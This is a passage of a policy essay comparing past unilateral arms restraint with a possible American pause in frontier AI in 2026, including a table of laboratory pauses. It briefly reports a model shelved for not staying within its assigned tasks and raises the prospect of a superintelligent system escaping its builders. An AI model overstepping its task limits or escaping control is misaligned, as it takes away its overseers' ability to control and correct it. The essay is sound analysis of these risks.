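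Western governments got proof only in October 1989, when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close the programme, without success. Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Inspection is also of little use if governments won't act on what it finds. Dodge and Hochberg give the older example of Germany, whose neighbours knew that it was breaking the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing.

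Even so, the United States lost little by going first. The Soviet Union could not deliver biological weapons to the American mainland outside Alaska, although it could have used them against Western Europe or China. It would probably have built just as many if America had kept its own. Nixon gave up weapons that his country didn't need, but hardly anyone in Washington thinks the country can do without frontier AI.

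### Gorbachev's eighteen months without a test

By 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons only underground. On 6 August that year, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet tests and invited the United States to join him. He first promised to stop until the end of the year, then extended the moratorium several times.

The Reagan administration refused to stop its own nuclear tests. It said that the Soviet Union had hurried through extra tests before stopping, that America needed tests to maintain its warheads and develop new ones, and that nobody could verify a ban properly. In July 1986 Gorbachev responded to the last objection by letting scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, put seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

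The Soviet moratorium did not change American policy, and the United States carried out more than 20 nuclear tests while it lasted. In December 1986 Moscow announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of the new year, which came on 3 February 1987. The Soviet Union tested again on 26 February.

Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing is the most awkward case for anyone who wants America to slow down first. The halt was long, clear and fairly easy to check, and he went to some trouble to make checking easier. Washington kept testing because Reagan's officials thought America had more to gain from new weapons than from a ban, and Soviet restraint gave them no reason to change their minds.

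Gorbachev did get some American cooperation later. In 1988 the Soviet Union and the United States each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. In October 1991 Gorbachev declared another one-year halt to nuclear testing, as his adviser Chernyaev recorded in his diary. This time Congress forced a nine-month moratorium on President Bush in 1992, which President Clinton extended. The Cold War was over by then, and America had much less use for new warheads.

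### The cuts of autumn 1991

The quickest response came in 1991. On 27 September, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, Bush announced on television that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, meant for battlefield use, from its surface ships and attack submarines.

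Gorbachev answered eight days later. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, he promised to destroy all nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles, and to move naval tactical weapons into storage. In January 1992 Yeltsin confirmed these promises for Russia and added others, including one to halve its air-launched tactical weapons. The promises were political rather than legal, and neither side could verify them (Corin, *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*).

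America finished withdrawing its weapons in 1992 and destroying them in 2003. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned their Soviet tactical weapons to Russia by the July 1992 deadline, although the Soviet Union had collapsed in the meantime.

It is harder to say what Russia did with its tactical nuclear weapons. In November 1991 the CIA estimated that Gorbachev's pledges would destroy almost three-quarters of the Soviet tactical arsenal, but it doubted that he could carry them out, according to a document excerpted by the Center for History and New Media. In 2005 the State Department complained that Russia had not reported what happened to several kinds of weapon. Outside estimates of the original arsenal ranged from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 weapons, and by 2017 about 1,850 were left. Even the lowest estimate implies a fall of about 85 per cent, though Russia would have retired many of the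 weapons anyway as they aged.

Moscow responded so quickly because it wanted much the same thing. Bush was worried that the Kremlin would lose control of its arsenal as the Soviet Union broke up, and the Kremlin had even more reason to worry. The American plan also took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier (National Security Archive, 2016), so Bush knew what he would like. Neither side was giving up much, because the Warsaw Pact had just dissolved and nobody was planning to fight a land war in Germany.

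This is the closest precedent for a pause in AI, because both sides feared losing control of something they owned. But the Soviet Union, unlike China today, was collapsing and could no longer afford an arms race.

### The race against a German bomb

A government can also fail to notice that its rival has stopped. Refugee physicists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany, where chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, would build one first. But in the first half of 1942, the German army concluded that no bomb could be ready in time to affect the war, and German scientists carried on with a small reactor programme. The Americans were just beginning the Manhattan Project, which eventually employed well over 100,000 people.

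In November 1944, investigators following the Allied armies found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg, which showed that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a scientist at Los Alamos, left soon afterwards because the reason for his work had gone, but nearly everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Americans tested their bomb in July, and they used two against Japan in August.

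Fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, and underestimating Germany's programme could have been catastrophic. But the Americans spent more than two years racing a rival that had largely given up, and by the time they found out, they had other reasons to finish the bomb. An American superintelligence project that began because of China might be just as hard to stop.

The Manhattan Project's secrecy also helped start the next race. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on fission. He guessed why and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a bomb. If AI companies stop releasing models without explanation, Beijing could draw the same conclusion, even if the companies have really slowed down.

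### Osgood's small steps

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, wanted to let a country go first without taking a large risk. He set out his method in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) and called it Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. It works roughly like this:

1. A government announces a small concession in advance, explains that it wants to reduce tension, and invites its rival to do something similar.
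2. It makes the concession on the promised date, whether or not the rival has agreed to anything, and in a way that the rival can check.
3. It keeps enough weapons to defend itself, so no single step puts the country in danger.
4. If the rival responds, the next step is larger. If the rival does nothing, the government tries a few more small steps. If the rival takes advantage, the government retaliates just enough to undo the gain, and then tries again.

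This differs from conditional restraint because the first step does not depend on the rival. Osgood thought that rivals who distrust each other would dismiss an offer as propaganda but find it harder to dismiss a step already taken.

Kennedy made a similar move in June 1963, when he announced in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev called it the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt", and the two sides agreed on the text of the test ban within seven weeks. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later treated this period as a real-life trial of Osgood's method. But the speech deserves only some of the credit, because the Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both leaders, their officials had been negotiating for years, and the American negotiator thought Khrushchev wanted a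 treaty partly to isolate China.

Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium followed Osgood's first two steps almost exactly but got no response for years. Taking small steps limits how much the first mover can lose, but it can't make a rival want to stop.

An AI version of Osgood's strategy might begin with the United States giving China a full technical report on an escaped model, or letting Chinese experts watch a month-long halt at one data centre. America is months ahead, so it could risk a few steps of this size. But China would have to see them as gifts. In 2026 Amodei proposed slowing down but also asked for tighter chip controls, a request Osgood would probably have advised him to leave out.

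### Making a promise believable

Chinese leaders might still doubt that American restraint would last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related problem, in which America is about to build AI powerful enough to defeat its rivals and China considers attacking first to prevent it. The question is whether Washington could convince Beijing that it would never use the AI to threaten China's survival.

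Patell and Guest do not discuss slowing development in their paper. But if China believed such a promise, it would have less to lose by coming second, and so less reason to race during an American slowdown.

One main difficulty is that a promise made today has to hold after America has become far more powerful, when the penalty for breaking it might look trivial. The other is that leaders are replaced, and people who gain great power can change.

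A government usually makes a promise believable by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds:

- **Tying hands.** The government pays only if it breaks its promise, for example by losing its reputation. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving China, and a country that dominated the world would have little need of a good name.
- **Sunk costs.** The government pays now, whatever it does later.
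- **Installment costs.** The government pays later, again whatever it does.
- **Reducible costs.** The government pays now and gets something back if it keeps its word.

Sunk and installment costs don't work well here as signals of peaceful intent because an aggressive government would pay them too. It would have even more to gain than a peaceful one from keeping China calm until its own AI was ready. A pause in training is a little more convincing than wasting money because it uses up some of the lead an aggressive government would need, but a pause of a few weeks uses up very little.

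Reducible costs look more promising. America could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy them if America attacked anyone. Kokotajlo's idea of building American data centres in Mongolia is similar. But it would be hard to decide how many chips were enough, and a country with very powerful AI might take them back.

The surest method would be to make an attack impossible, perhaps by building AI that refuses to help with one. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and China would need to know that America had no secret models. Even a model that always refused might, during ordinary research, invent something that an army could use without the model's help.

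Patell and Guest also suggest more modest measures, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how models should behave, and giving Congress more say over a first strike. None would be enough alone, but Beijing would only have to be confident enough of American intentions to think that waiting was safer than starting a war.

Chinese observers may also treat American companies as part of the American state. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players, Chinese military researchers repeatedly connected the company's abilities with American power, according to work that Patell and Guest cite. Beijing could therefore see a pause by OpenAI as American restraint, but would judge it alongside everything else it sees America do. In autumn 2026, that included the president's refusal to slow down and new limits on renting chips.

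### The laboratories' own pauses in 2026

American laboratories held back several times in 2026, without any promise from China:

| When | Who | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Public release of Mythos | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its newest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
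| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability and some riskier training tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks |
| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | No end date announced |
| October | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

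*Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's August measures, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes Anthropic's. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks.

Most of these measures were narrow. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public but continued to develop models. On 7 April it disclosed that an early version had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, one of them 27 years old, and it let selected organisations use the model to fix such flaws. Dodge and Hochberg object that this delayed the spread of the model's hacking ability without containing it, but delay was the purpose, because software companies needed time to repair their products.

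Chinese laboratories kept releasing models. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. On 21 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, DeepSeek released an experimental version of V4 Flash that could handle more than text, Bloomberg reported. Xiaomi followed in September with MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it said outscored Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on Artificial Analysis's index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was out by November. Zhipu did reportedly postpone some models that autumn, but the reason was a shortage of compute.

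These events do not show that China took advantage of the American pauses. Developers prepare a model for months before they release it, so DeepSeek must have begun work on its August model long before OpenAI paused. Chinese laboratories also still had American work to follow, because the American frontier kept advancing while individual companies paused. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, at about the time OpenAI was stopping its training, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later.

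Even if every American company had stopped for six weeks, nobody could have seen the effect on China. By the simple formula in Gan's paper, a Chinese follower seven months behind would have closed the gap to 5.6 months of progress if it learned nothing from the Americans, and to 5.7 months if it got 80 per cent of its speed by following them. The difference is about three days, whereas the uncertainty in Epoch AI's scores can shift the estimated gap by two or three months.

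The two followers move apart only as the halt goes on:

| Length of a complete American halt | Gap left if the follower learns nothing from the leader | Gap left if 80% of its speed comes from the leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 5.6 months | 5.7 months | About 3 days |
| 3 months | 4.0 months | 4.5 months | About 2 weeks |
| 7 months | None | 2.2 months | 2.2 months |

So a halt would have to last about as long as America's lead before the measurements could distinguish the two. By then, if the pessimists were right, America would have lost the whole lead.

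Short pauses could matter much more later. In Gan's 18-month run-up to AI that surpasses human scientists, a laboratory makes half of its progress in the last three months, so six weeks at that stage would be a large part of the race. The pauses of 2026 are a poor guide to how Beijing would respond to one so late.

### Comparing AI with nuclear and biological weapons

| Who held back first | What it gave up | What others could check | What the rival did |
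|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1958 | Nuclear tests | Large explosions, but not all small underground ones | Agreed to a joint halt, which the Soviet Union ended in 1961 |
| United States, 1969 | Biological weapons | Very little | Signed a treaty and secretly expanded its programme |
| Soviet Union, 1985 | Nuclear tests | Most explosions, with American seismometers nearby from 1986 | Kept testing |
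| United States, 1991 | Many tactical nuclear weapons | Very little | Responded within eight days and probably made most of the promised cuts |
| Germany, 1942 | A full-scale bomb programme, for its own reasons | Nothing until late 1944 | Raced on without knowing |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Some training and some releases | Releases, but not training | Chinese laboratories kept releasing models |

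A rival's response depended more on what it wanted than on how easily it could check the other side's restraint. Washington ignored Moscow's halt of 1985, even though it was well monitored, while Moscow matched the American cuts of 1991 without verification. But inspection still mattered when a rival had a reason to cheat. The lack of it let the Soviet Union cheat over biological weapons for almost two decades.

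AI differs from these weapons most in its commercial value. No company lost customers when Kennedy stopped nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and anthrax bombs have no civilian market. A government that halts frontier AI gives up income, better medicines and more productive factories as well as military power. Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI as a kind of weapon that governments can count and limit. According to their note, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section that makes this argument. They compare AI with civilian nuclear technology, which America began to share in the 1950s and which sometimes helped countries build bombs. But AI's commercial value makes it easier for a rival to keep watch, because companies that want customers have to show what their models can do.

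AI is harder to hide than a biological weapons programme but easier to hide than a nuclear test in the atmosphere. Such a test spreads radioactive dust that other countries can collect. A biological weapons laboratory looks like any other laboratory, and the Soviet programme Biopreparat hid behind real civilian research. A frontier data centre is much easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory, but a better algorithm is as easy to hide as a flask of germs.

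All three can hurt the people who build them. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the programme continued for more than a decade. Fallout from tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States, according to a 2001 government study cited by Burr and Montford. Governments tolerated these losses because they were small compared with what the weapons seemed to offer, and because a stored warhead does not try to escape. A superintelligent system might try, and it could threaten the government that built it as much as that government's enemies. If leaders on both sides believed that, they would have a stronger reason to stop than Nixon or Gorbachev had.
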